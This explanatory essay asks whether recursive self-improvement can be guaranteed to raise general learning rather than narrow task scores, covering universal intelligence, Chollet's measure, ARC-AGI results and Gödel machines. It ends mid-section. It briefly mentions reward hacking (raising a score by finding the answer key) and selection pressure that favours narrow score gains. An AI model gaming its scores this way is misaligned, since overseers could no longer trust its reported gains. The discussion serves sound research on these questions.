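# Whether recursive self-improvement can be guaranteed to improve general learning ability rather than narrow task performance

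## What is the difference between learning ability and task performance?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system changes itself and the changed system makes the next change. The idea dates back at least to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design even better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vernor Vinge quotes this condition in *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

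Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. A fast, or hard, takeoff is abrupt, while a slow, or soft, takeoff takes a long time.

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002) turned Good's idea into a design goal, the "seed AI", which is an AI built for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky divides an improving process into an improver, which makes the changes, and a content base, which is what gets changed. Human culture is a *weakly* self-improving process. Knowledge makes further knowledge easier to get, so the content base grows faster and faster, but the improver (the human brain) has stayed roughly constant. In a *strongly* self-improving process, gains in the content base also make the improver more intelligent. Yudkowsky did not conclude that growth must be explosive from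 the start, because a young seed AI would be a poor programmer and its human developers would do nearly all the useful work. The analogy with culture doesn't show that early progress must be at least exponential or that later progress can be at most exponential.

Good and Yudkowsky both assume general ability in their arguments. Good can infer that a machine better than people would also be better at designing machines because he imagines a machine that is better at everything. The same inference would not follow for a machine that beats people only at chess. Yudkowsky writes that seed AI is useful only once there is some intelligence to work with, and most of his paper is about the general intelligence that has to come first. Neither argues that a system with narrow skills would become general by changing itself.

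### What a system can change

A typical AI agent today is a language model inside a harness, the code around the model that controls its prompts, tools, memory and search. In a survey of the field, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, write one round of improvement as

$$X^{(k+1)} = \mathcal{I}^{(k)}\left(X^{(k)};\, \Phi^{(k)}\right)$$

Here $X^{(k)}$ is whatever the system changes at version $k$, $\Phi^{(k)}$ is the feedback that guides the change, and $\mathcal{I}^{(k)}$ is the improver, the part of the system that proposes changes. (Liu and colleagues also count testing the changes and choosing among them as the improver's work.)

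The memory and the harness are the easiest things to change. A system can save notes on what worked, add a tool or rewrite its own prompts without changing the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Changing the weights requires more training. In STaR, one of the methods in the survey, a model writes out chains of reasoning, a filter discards some of them, and the model trains on the rest. The most far-reaching changes are to the process that trains the system's successor, including the data, practice tasks, reward signal and learning algorithm. The effect of such a change isn't visible until a training run is over, so it is much slower to test than a new prompt.

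A model that criticises and rewrites its own draft improves that draft, but this does not count as better learning ability if nothing reusable has changed, because the model will approach the next task the same way as before.

The superscript on $\mathcal{I}$ matters because if the improver is the same at every $k$, the process is repeated optimisation by a fixed method, which is Yudkowsky's weak case. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen et al., 2026) holds that repeated optimisation alone does not establish recursive improvement, and the Alignment Forum reserves the term for systems that get better at improving themselves. On a looser usage, any system that keeps changing itself qualifies, whether or not it gets better at doing so.

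### What a change can improve

Task performance is how well a system does on a given set of tasks, according to some score. Most self-improving systems use one such score, the selection score, to decide whether to keep a change. General learning ability is how quickly and how well a system acquires skill at tasks it was not prepared for, given limited experience. Measuring it requires held-out tasks, which played no part in making or choosing the changes. Aemphasis third ability is making further improvements. Researchers judge this by how good a system's descendants are, a property they call metaproductivity, which may differ from the system's own score.

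A system's memory could gain a file of solved problems or a routine for recording which hypotheses each failed attempt has ruled out. The file raises the system's score on those problems and probably on similar ones. The routine might help with any task that involves trial and error, including AI research, but it might not raise the selection score if the system already solves the known tasks at the first attempt. When a gain made on some tasks carries over to others, it is called transfer. Training a model's weights can likewise leave it with memorised answers or with a better way of learning. Researchers who aim for the latter by training on many different tasks call this approach meta-learning.

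A system can also raise its score by reward hacking, which means scoring higher without getting better at what the score was meant to measure, for instance by finding the answer key.

The three quantities may not rise together, though there is reason to expect them to. A system that learns faster should pick up AI research faster, and a better AI researcher should find better learning algorithms. But Liu and colleagues warn that more capable agents are not necessarily better at producing further improvements. Whether higher task scores bring better learning also depends a good deal on what "better learning" means, and there are two well-known attempts to define it mathematically.

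### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, theorists of machine learning, took a range of expert definitions of intelligence and boiled them down to one idea: intelligence is how well an agent can reach its goals across many different environments. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, then wrote the idea as a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

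The symbols have these meanings.

- $\pi$ is the agent: a rule that takes the whole history of observations, rewards and actions so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- $\mu$ is an environment: a rule that takes the same history and gives a probability for each possible next observation and reward. Chess is one environment, and guessing the result of two coin tosses is another.
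- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$, a number between 0 and 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed general-purpose computer, the "reference machine".

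$\Upsilon(\pi)$ is therefore a weighted sum of the agent's rewards over every environment in $E$. Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 30-bit program about one billionth. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to express Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data.

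Learning affects an agent's score because the agent isn't told which environment it is in. The faster it works that out from the history, the more reward it collects. Legg and Hutter compare IBM's chess computer Deep Blue with a very basic learner that keeps a table of which action has brought reward after which observation, picks the best entry 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. Deep Blue earns a lot of reward in chess, but chess takes many bits to describe, so its weight is tiny, and Deep Blue earns almost nothing in nearly every other environment. The basic learner plays chess badly but has the higher $\Upsilon$ because it exploits simple regularities in nearly every environment. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, has the highest possible $\Upsilon$. It considers every computable environment in proportion to its weight and its fit with the history, and always takes the action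 with the greatest expected reward.

Nobody can compute $\Upsilon$, because that would require identifying the shortest program that does a given job. Confirming that a program is the shortest means knowing what every shorter program does, but some of those never stop running, and there is no general method for telling which. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that longer calculations get closer to the value without showing how close they are. A practical test therefore generates a finite sample of programs that describe environments, runs the agent in each, and weights the scores by program length. Legg and Hutter warn that if the tester works through the programs in order without resetting the agent in between, the agent may learn how the test generates environments and score higher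 for that reason. This warning applies especially to a system that changes itself.

The other difficulty is the choice of reference machine. Changing the machine changes $K$ by at most a constant, the length of a program that lets the new machine imitate the old one. This is harmless for most uses of Kolmogorov complexity, but here $K$ is in an exponent, so a shift of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter admitted that a different machine could reorder agents, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, provided the machines were simple.

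*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how strongly Legg-Hutter intelligence can depend on the weights given to environments. The construction starts with any computable rule of behaviour, such as "always go left". It then defines an environment that behaves like the ordinary weighted mixture of all environments as long as the agent goes left, but gives no reward forever after the first time it does not. This environment receives almost all the weight. An agent that is optimal under the new weights goes left, unless going left would bring almost no expected reward. "Always go left" then comes arbitrarily close to the maximum score, while AIXI, built for the old weights, can come arbitrarily close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective". The weights in this construction are plainly perverse, but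 there is no accepted definition of a natural machine that would rule them out.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for giving more weight to simple ones. A theorem that some self-change raises $\Upsilon$ would therefore be about one particular weighting of environments, which somebody has to choose.

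### Skill-acquisition efficiency

$\Upsilon$ also has no term for what the agent knew at the start, so an agent that learns fast and one that starts with a lot of built-in knowledge can get the same score. François Chollet (2019) treats this as the central problem in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Developers can make a system as skilled as they like at a given task by using built-in knowledge or unlimited training data, but that skill doesn't indicate how well the system will do on another task. We can safely infer intelligence from skill in people because nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it using abilities that would also have served for other things. We can't safely make the same inference about a chess program, which may have acquired its skill without such abilities.

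Chollet separates an "intelligent system" from the "skill programs" that it produces. The system trains on a task and outputs a program, and a tester then runs that program, frozen, on new situations from the same task. Skill belongs to the program. Intelligence belongs to the system and is the efficiency with which it turns prior knowledge and experience into skill:

$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}}\left[\, \omega_T\, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\, \frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}} \right]$$

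The average runs over the tasks $T$ in some chosen scope. $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and $\omega_T$ is the value the evaluator places on solving it. $C$ is a curriculum, the sequence of situations and feedback that the system trains on. The sum includes only the curricula after which the system reaches $\theta_T$, each weighted by its probability $p_C$. The fraction is the most important part of the formula. $P$ (priors) is the share of the shortest solution that the system's starting state already supplies. $E$ (experience) is the amount of relevant and novel information that training adds, relative to the length of that solution. $GD$ (generalisation difficulty) is the share of the solution still missing given both the starting state and the shortest program that performs perfectly on the training situations.

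Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long. One system's starting state supplies 600 of those bits, training provides 300 bits of relevant new information, and the best training-time program together with the starting state leaves 200 bits unexplained. The fraction is 0.2 / (0.6 + 0.3), or about 0.22. Another system starts with only 100 of the bits, gets the same 300 from training, and has 700 left unexplained. Its fraction is 0.7 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.75. If both reach the threshold, they have the same skill, but the task contributes about eight times as much for the system that started with less.

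Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty, the least intuitive of these terms, with points on a line. A learner sees −0.75 with the label "false" and 0.15 with the label "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if greater than zero". This rule fails on the next point, −0.1, whose correct label is "true", while a learner that had stored both points and copied the label of the nearest one would have got it right. Being ready for unexpected cases requires keeping information that the most compact summary of the past discards. This is in tension with Legg and Hutter's reliance on Occam's razor but does not flatly contradict it, because they apply the razor to models of the environment, while Chollet's warning applies to programs for acting in it.

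Chollet's formula shares the difficulties of $\Upsilon$. It also relies on the lengths of shortest programs, which are not computable, and Chollet speaks only of optimising some computable approximation. An evaluator chooses the scope and the values $\omega_T$, as with the reference machine for $\Upsilon$. Chollet wants to control for knowledge about the world but not for built-in learning strategies, since those "*are* intelligence", and concedes that the line between the two is partly subjective. This matters for self-improvement because a self-improving system constantly changes its own starting state, and whether a given change counts as added knowledge or greater intelligence may depend on where someone draws that line.

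Chollet requires test tasks to be new to the system's developers as well as to the system, because developers can build in what they know. In a self-improving system, the part that chooses changes is one of the developers. If it used a task to choose those changes, the task no longer seems to count as new, even if the part that solves it has never encountered it.

### A fair comparison with people, and the ARC-AGI results

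To compare an AI system fairly with a human learner, Chollet holds three things equal. Both must be able to learn the same scope of tasks, both should start with similar prior knowledge, and the tester must fix a level of skill that both can reach, because comparing the highest level each attains would measure skill instead of learning ability. The better learner is the one that needs less experience to reach the fixed level. If a person learns a game in an afternoon and a program needs a million rounds to play it equally well, the person is the better learner of that game, even if the program becomes the better player with more practice.

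The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) was Chollet's attempt at a test along these lines. Each task shows an average of 3.3 pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and draw the exact output for a new grid within three tries. To keep test-takers' prior knowledge comparable, the tasks draw only on what developmental psychologists call core knowledge: an understanding that objects hold together and persist, an understanding that some things act towards goals, and a grasp of small numbers and elementary geometry. The tasks contain no words or pictures of real things. The first version had 400 training tasks and 600 evaluation tasks, and Chollet kept 200 of the evaluation tasks private.

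The test has since had two harder editions. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format of static puzzles, while ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, puts an agent into small interactive games without telling it the rules or the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which organises the test, released its 2026 results on December 4. *ARC Prize 2026* (Hamza Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams scored above 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. The best team scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the winner a year earlier. The winning entry in the ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56%. Outside the competition, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a special setup.

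A model's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends heavily on its setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this model, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 62.7% with the standard harness, in a run that cost $26,000. The same model scored 99.9% with what ARC Prize calls a Provider Adapter, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026). NVIDIA (2026) raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from about 30% to 100% with a new harness called AVO. The clearest case is OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The two settings let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning from earlier steps and compact the record of that reasoning as it grew. The model then solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

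In these comparisons, the same weights, without retraining, produced a poor learner in one harness and an excellent one in another. A score for learning ability therefore measures the whole system, and a self-improving system could make real gains in learning by changing only its harness. OpenAI's two settings look like a general improvement because remembering what one has already tried is part of learning almost anything. A harness that engineers had fitted to small grid games would not look like a general improvement, because their knowledge of the games would count among the system's priors.

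The best systems now learn unfamiliar abstract puzzles well enough to saturate the test, but researchers dispute how far this conclusion extends beyond such puzzles. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the possibility that ARC measures aptitude at one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. *Continual-ARC* (2026) argues more specifically that ARC measures whether a system acquires a skill once, within a single episode, but not whether it retains the skill or benefits from it on similar tasks it has never met. It proposes testing systems on a long stream of ARC tasks, some of them from a program that generates new instances of any ARC-AGI-1 training task on demand. That program somewhat undercuts the original design, because Chollet wanted tasks for which nobody could generate new data at will, so that practice could not raise a system's score.

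Efficiency has also come to mean something slightly different. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task, whereas Chollet's formula counts information and leaves out money and computing power, which the 2019 paper mentions only as possible additions. A system can learn from few examples while using a lot of computation, and several of the best current systems probably do.

### Two systems compared

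A made-up case shows how learning ability and task performance can differ. Systems A and B are each tested on ten tasks that their improvers have used throughout, and then on one new task after getting 100 examples of it.

| | Average on ten known tasks | New task, after 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 20 |
| System B | 70 | 60 |

A performs better on the known tasks, but B is better at learning. Suppose A and B are two versions of a single system, and a self-change turns B into A. If the selection score is the average on the known tasks, it rises by 20 points and the change is kept, although the system has become a much worse learner. The change would still be kept if the new task were added to the average, because A averages 83.6 over the eleven tasks and B averages 69.1.

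Which version is more useful depends on how often new tasks turn up. If a fraction $p$ of the work is new, A's expected performance is $90(1-p) + 20p$ and B's is $70(1-p) + 60p$. The two are equal at $p = 1/3$. A does better below that and B does better above it, so A is the right choice for work that hardly changes. This is a small example of Leike and Hutter's point that rankings depend on how tasks are weighted.

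The table also omits the scores on the new task before the 100 examples, which Chollet's formula would require. If B started at 55 because the task resembled something it knew, and A started at zero, then B gained 5 points from the examples and A gained 20, so A was the better learner. To measure *general* learning, a tester would also need many kinds of task that differ from one another and from the original ten.

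Neither column shows which system would be better at improving other systems. One way to test this is to have A and B each propose changes to identical copies of a third system, with the same budget, and compare the results. B would probably do better, since improving an unfamiliar system is itself a new task. But if A's ten known tasks were all programming tasks and the third system were code, A might well do better.

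### What "guaranteed" can mean

The claim that self-improvement is guaranteed to raise general learning ability could mean any of four things, and each requires quite different evidence.

It could mean that there is a *proof* that, under certain assumptions, every change the system accepts will raise some formally defined quantity. The standard example is the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. A proof allows no exceptions as long as its assumptions hold, but its value depends on those assumptions and on the quantity chosen, which is why the trouble with $\Upsilon$ matters.

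A guarantee could mean that the result is *statistically bounded*, so that the true gain is very likely to be at least a certain size. Suppose each task gives a score between 0 and 100, and a tester compares the old and new systems on tasks drawn at random. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 600 held-out tasks are enough for 95% confidence that the true average gain is at most 10 points below the measured one. If the system picks the best of 100 candidate changes on the same tasks, the number rises to about 1,500, because with more candidates there is a greater chance that one looks good by luck. The bound applies only to tasks from the same source, so it does not cover new kinds of tasks, which are what general learning ability is about.

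A weaker claim is that *incentives or selection favour* the result. Perhaps a system with almost any long-term goal would have reason to prefer general learning to one more narrow skill, or the procedure for keeping changes tends to reject narrow ones. Such an argument supports an expected direction of change but gives little information about its size or the exceptions. Incentives or selection can also favour the opposite result, as when selection by score turned B into A.

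Finally, it could mean *regularly observed*, in that self-improving systems have become better learners each time someone has checked. This kind of guarantee is stronger when people have checked many different systems and the next system resembles them. The record so far is short. Wen and colleagues find that existing systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing more of them, but that no study has yet established that self-improvement can accelerate reliably.

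## Can a mathematical proof guarantee that a self-change improves general learning?

A proof can guarantee that a self-change raises whatever quantity the designers specified as the system's goal. It guarantees better general learning only if that quantity rewards general learning and the designers' assumptions about the world are true. Nobody has built a full version of the Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber (2003) set out in *Gödel Machines*, but most later proposals keep its structure and drop one part of it.

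### How the Gödel machine works

The machine is a computer with a lifetime of $T$ time steps. Its initial program, $p$, has two parts that run side by side. One is a problem solver, which deals with the environment and can be any existing learning algorithm, even a poor one. The other is a proof searcher, which looks for rewrites of $p$ that are provably useful. A rewrite may change any part of $p$, including the proof searcher.

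The designers also supply a set of axioms, $\mathcal{A}$, which describe

- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the machine's memory
- the initial program itself
- the environment, either completely or as a set of possibilities
- the rewards, and the costs of acting and computing
- the utility function $u$, which is the machine's overall goal
- the ordinary rules of arithmetic and probability.

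A typical utility function is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right]$$

Here $s$ is the full state of the machine, $Env$ is the state of the environment, $t$ is the current time and $r(\tau)$ is the reward at step $\tau$. The expectation $E_\mu$ is taken over $\mu$, a probability distribution for the environment's behavior. The designers don't need to know $\mu$, but they have to state a set of distributions that contains it.

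The proof searcher runs many small programs that write proofs line by line. A program can add a line only by citing an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines or recording what is in memory, so an invalid step can't get in. The program can also write a candidate rewrite, which Schmidhuber calls *switchprog*. The machine then checks whether the last line of the proof is the "target theorem":

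$$u(\text{run } switchprog \text{ at time } t_1) \;>\; u(\text{keep running } p \text{ at time } t_1)$$

If it is, and $t_1$ has not yet passed, the machine runs the rewrite. The machine may also replace its own utility function, provided the replacement is better according to the old one.

The right-hand side of the inequality is the utility of continuing to run $p$. Running $p$ includes continuing to search, so this utility already counts every better rewrite that the searcher might find later. This gives Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem. For any utility function that the designers can formalise, and assuming that $\mathcal{A}$ is consistent, starting a proved rewrite has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. If waiting were at least as good, the target theorem would be false, and the machine could not have proved it. This argument requires the axioms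 to be true as well as consistent, because consistent axioms can still imply false statements. The utility of switching likewise covers the rest of the machine's lifetime, including any changes the new program will make to itself.

"Globally optimal" here means optimal relative to the utility function, the axioms, the available time and memory, and the initial proof searcher. A proved rewrite need not be the best possible program, and the machine may never find a rewrite. A machine with a slow searcher may be right to accept a modest rewrite because finding a better one would take too long. Schmidhuber's initial searcher divides its time among all possible proof-writing programs, giving longer programs exponentially less. It is slower than the best of them by a constant factor, which is about $10^{30}$ if that program is 100 bits long.

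### Three known games, then a thousand unknown ones

Learning does not appear in the theorem. Suppose the axioms state that the machine will spend its last billion steps playing only three small games, such as noughts and crosses, which a perfect player never loses. The machine earns a point for each game it doesn't lose, and the rules allow one game per 100 steps. At present its learning algorithm shares the processor with the proof searcher, finishes a game every 1,000 steps and avoids defeat 90% of the time. At that rate it would earn 900,000 points.

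Now the searcher writes a table that gives the right move in every position. Playing from the table takes 100 steps a game and would earn 10 million points, the most any program could earn. The machine can prove this by checking every position. Waiting would lose points, so the target theorem follows. The rewrite installs the table and deletes both the learner and the proof searcher to save time.

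The machine has lost all its general learning ability and will never improve itself again, yet the theorem has worked as intended. Schmidhuber lists such cases among the possible self-improvements, noting that in some uninteresting environments "reward is maximized by becoming dumb".

Different axioms give a different result. Suppose each task is an unlabeled game drawn at random from a thousand, and the machine plays 100 rounds for up to one point each. Suppose also that tables for three of the games score 100 points on those games and nothing on the rest. A learner that experiments for 20 rounds and then plays perfectly scores 80 points on any game. If the three games come up with probability $q$, the tables average $100q$ points, so replacing the learner with tables is an improvement only when $q > 0.8$. (A machine with enough memory would keep both.) A rewrite that cuts the learner's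 experiments from 20 rounds to 10 raises its average from 80 to 90 whatever $q$ is, so the proved gain is a gain in learning.

But this learner need only be general within the thousand games. Ten well-chosen yes-or-no observations could be enough to tell them apart, so the best program might be a thousand tables and a short routine for picking one. It would play any other game badly. Real learning is worth keeping only if the family of environments is too large and varied to store. Schmidhuber gives the example of a robot that must find hidden petrol depots in partly unknown surroundings and earns reward for staying alive. The axioms assume only that the surroundings are unlikely to react in ways that are hard to compute. A useful rewrite there might add a routine for running experiments, because the expected value of what the robot finds out counts towards its utility.

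In *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers define a "Gödel agent" as the most flexible and self-improving agent relative to a stated family of environments and a time horizon. Using Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence as the utility function would cover every computable environment, but the guarantee would then depend on the arbitrary choice of reference machine.

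The axioms about the environment matter as much as the utility function. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that an agent has to assume prior probabilities about its environment before it can prove anything about that environment, so its proofs are no more reliable than statistical calculations from the same assumptions. A machine whose axioms wrongly rule out a fourth game will delete its learner, even though its proof is valid.

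### Improvements that the machine cannot prove

By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system of the usual kind that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine must therefore miss some helpful rewrites, even with unlimited time. Schmidhuber accepts this and adds that one can construct environments in which the machine never proves a target theorem. With limited time, the machine also misses improvements whose proofs are too long to find.

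In practice, nobody has axioms that imply a new training method will make a large language model learn unfamiliar tasks faster. Researchers find out by training the model. Better automated theorem provers would speed up the search for proofs, but they wouldn't supply the facts about the world that such a proof needs.

Some improvements are easy to prove. If a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher and takes almost no time to carry out, it is worth making under nearly any utility function, so the machine doesn't have to calculate the exact utility. Provable improvements are therefore likely to be mostly gains in speed, or gains on tasks whose rules the axioms state in full. A faster program learns more per hour, but it doesn't necessarily learn more from each example, which is what Chollet's definition of intelligence measures.

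### Trusting a successor's proofs

Another problem arises when the new program will also rely on proofs. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve similar agents in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. The most straightforward formal version fails because of a difficulty known as the Löbian obstacle.

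Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, explain it with a simple design. An agent has a safe fallback action. It takes a different action only if one of its components supplies a proof, in some formal theory $T$, that the different action is at least as good. From the outside, we can see that this agent never does worse than its fallback: either it takes the fallback, or there is a proof that its choice is no worse. The last step assumes that whatever $T$ proves is true. If the agent is to approve a successor of the same design by the same argument, it has to make that step inside $T$, for every statement $\varphi$:

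$$T \vdash \Box_T\, \varphi \rightarrow \varphi$$

The box means "$T$ proves", so the formula states that $T$ proves "if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true". By Löb's theorem, $T$ can prove this for a particular $\varphi$ only if it already proves $\varphi$. A theory that proved it for every statement would also prove that 0 = 1. The agent therefore cannot endorse the proofs of a successor that uses the same theory, even if the successor is almost identical to the agent.

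Fallenstein and Soares show that an agent given this trust as an extra assumption can put off its goal forever, a problem they call the procrastination paradox. Suppose the agent's only goal is that somebody presses a button at some point. It reasons that waiting is safe, because its next self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. Every later self reasons the same way, so the button never gets pressed. An agent without the extra trust cannot justify waiting, so it presses the button.

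Fallenstein and Soares show that both problems carry over to Gödel machines. A Gödel machine cannot prove the consistency of a successor that uses the same theory. It also has trouble with the other side of the target theorem, the value of continuing to search, because it cannot rule out that its own theory is inconsistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the searcher could "prove" anything and might stumble on an optimal policy. This doesn't contradict Schmidhuber's theorem, which applies only once the machine has a proof, but it means such proofs may be very hard to find.

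The obstacle affects some rewrites more than others. A lookup table doesn't produce proofs, so a machine can evaluate it without trusting anyone's reasoning. In the three games, the table earned as much as any program could, so nothing the searcher might have found later could have earned more. Rewrites that remove reasoning can therefore be easier to approve than rewrites that keep or extend it, but recursive self-improvement needs a successor that can still reason about further changes.

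Several partial solutions exist. The agent can move to a weaker theory at each rewrite, but an agent that starts seven levels up can rewrite itself only seven times. Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of theories in which each one proves the next reliable for statements of a restricted form, such as "at no time does the AI destroy the world", which a computation can check for each moment. Fallenstein and Soares show that comparisons of discounted future reward can take this form, which allows unlimited rewrites in their model, though they could not extend the technique to Gödel machines. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests limiting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite, so that the new part can think but not act. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the rules for reasoning about knowledge and belief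 so that Löb's theorem no longer causes a contradiction. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

An agent can also reason with probabilities, to which Löb's theorem does not apply. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch results for agents that follow updateless decision theory, meaning they act as they would have wanted to commit to acting beforehand. If utility depends only on outward behaviour, an agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because realistic agents work out what to do as situations arise. For an agent that chooses one action at a time, they have to assume that it coordinates with itself, which they call "bold and unjustifiable". Using probabilities also doesn't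 avoid every problem, since Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier probabilistic system suffered from the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

Even a satisfactory theorem of this kind would show only that an agent keeps some property, such as a goal, when it has the chance to change it. That would be valuable for safety, but keeping a property does not make an agent better at learning.

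### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem rules out a general checker that takes any proposed self-change and correctly reports whether it is an improvement. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function the program computes has a given property, unless every such function has the property or none does.

To see why this applies to learning, take any program $h$ and build a modified agent that runs $h$ first and switches to a better learning method if $h$ finishes. If $h$ never finishes, the agent runs it forever and does nothing else. The modification is therefore an improvement exactly when $h$ finishes. An algorithm that could always determine whether a modification is an improvement could also determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can do. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) establishes limits of this type for the relation between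 an agent and a proposed modification, whereas Rice's theorem usually concerns one program at a time.

Schmidhuber considers Rice's theorem largely irrelevant to a Gödel machine, because the theorem concerns functions with infinitely many inputs, while a real machine faces a limited number of events in a limited life. A machine with a fixed deadline could in principle run $h$ until the deadline. The machine also doesn't need a perfect checker, because it can reject every change it fails to prove useful. This reply seems right to me about avoiding bad changes, but the machine may also reject most of the good ones.

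*The Self-Improvement Problem* also contains a result about drift, in which an agent's goals stay the same but its true score falls because the check uses a proxy that differs from the real objective. A perfect verifier would not prevent this, since it would still be checking the proxy.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems bear on what "general" learning ability can mean. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), David Wolpert and William Macready proved that any two search methods that never try the same point twice do equally well when averaged over all possible problems, weighted equally. Wolpert had already proved similar results for learning from examples.

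In a small example, a task consists of three labels, each 0 or 1, and the learner sees the first two and has to predict the third. Of the eight possible tasks, exactly two fit any given pair of first labels, one ending in 0 and the other in 1. If all eight tasks are weighted equally, every learner is right half the time on average, so no self-change can raise its average accuracy.

If the tasks 000 and 111 instead have a weight of 1/4 each and the other six have a weight of 1/12 each, a learner that repeats the second label is right with probability 2/3, and one that predicts the opposite is right with probability 1/3. The first learner does better only because of the weights, and weights that favoured alternating labels would reverse the order.

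General learning is still possible because real-world problems are far from an equal mixture of all conceivable problems. Most conceivable problems have no pattern, and nobody needs a machine that does well on them. But, as with universal intelligence, somebody has to choose how to weight the problems, and no theorem that assumes a weighting can prove that the weighting matches the problems the system will actually meet.

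### Learning from a sample of tasks

If nobody can write down the right weighting, a system might learn it from examples instead. In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000), Jonathan Baxter worked out how many examples this takes. He assumes a fixed source that produces tasks at random. The learner sees $n$ tasks with $m$ examples of each and uses them to choose a bias, which is a restricted set of solutions to consider for a new task. A good bias contains a good solution to most tasks from the source and is small enough for the learner to find that solution quickly.

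The number of tasks that is enough grows as

$$n = O\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{C}{\delta}\right)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed gap between performance on the training tasks and on new ones, $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and $C$ is a measure of capacity, roughly the number of noticeably different biases the learner can choose from. More examples of the same ten tasks don't help with this requirement, because $n$ is still ten.

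Sharing a bias across tasks also reduces the number of examples each task needs. If $n$ tasks share a representation with $b$ adjustable numbers, and each task needs another $a$, the examples needed per task grow in proportion to $a + b/n$. With $b = 10{,}000$ and $a = 10$, this sum is 10,010 for a single task, 110 for 100 tasks and 20 for 1,000. Once the learner has a good representation, the examples needed for a new task grow in proportion to $a$ alone. Baxter's result comes closest of those here to a guarantee of better learning ability, because it concerns how much experience a system needs on tasks it has never seen.

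Like the bound from Hoeffding's inequality, though, Baxter's theorem covers only tasks from the same source. If a fraction $d$ of future tasks comes from a different source, the average error, on a scale from 0 to 1, can exceed the bound by as much as $d$. When all the tasks come from a different source, $d$ is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. The system may still do well on them, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

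Self-modification can also change the capacity. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), Wang and colleagues proved in 2025 that standard learning guarantees still hold after self-modification if and only if the models that the system can turn itself into have bounded capacity. They measure capacity by VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of models can label in every possible way. They propose accepting a change only if it improves the validation score by a set margin and keeps capacity under a cap. The cap is a problem for recursive self-improvement because a system that can expand its own range of models without limit loses the guarantee.

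### A statistical test for every self-change

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, keep Schmidhuber's rule that a change needs a certificate, but replace the proof with a statistical test. (The Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines also do without proofs and use test results to guide their search.) Utility is the average score on examples drawn from a fixed distribution $P$:

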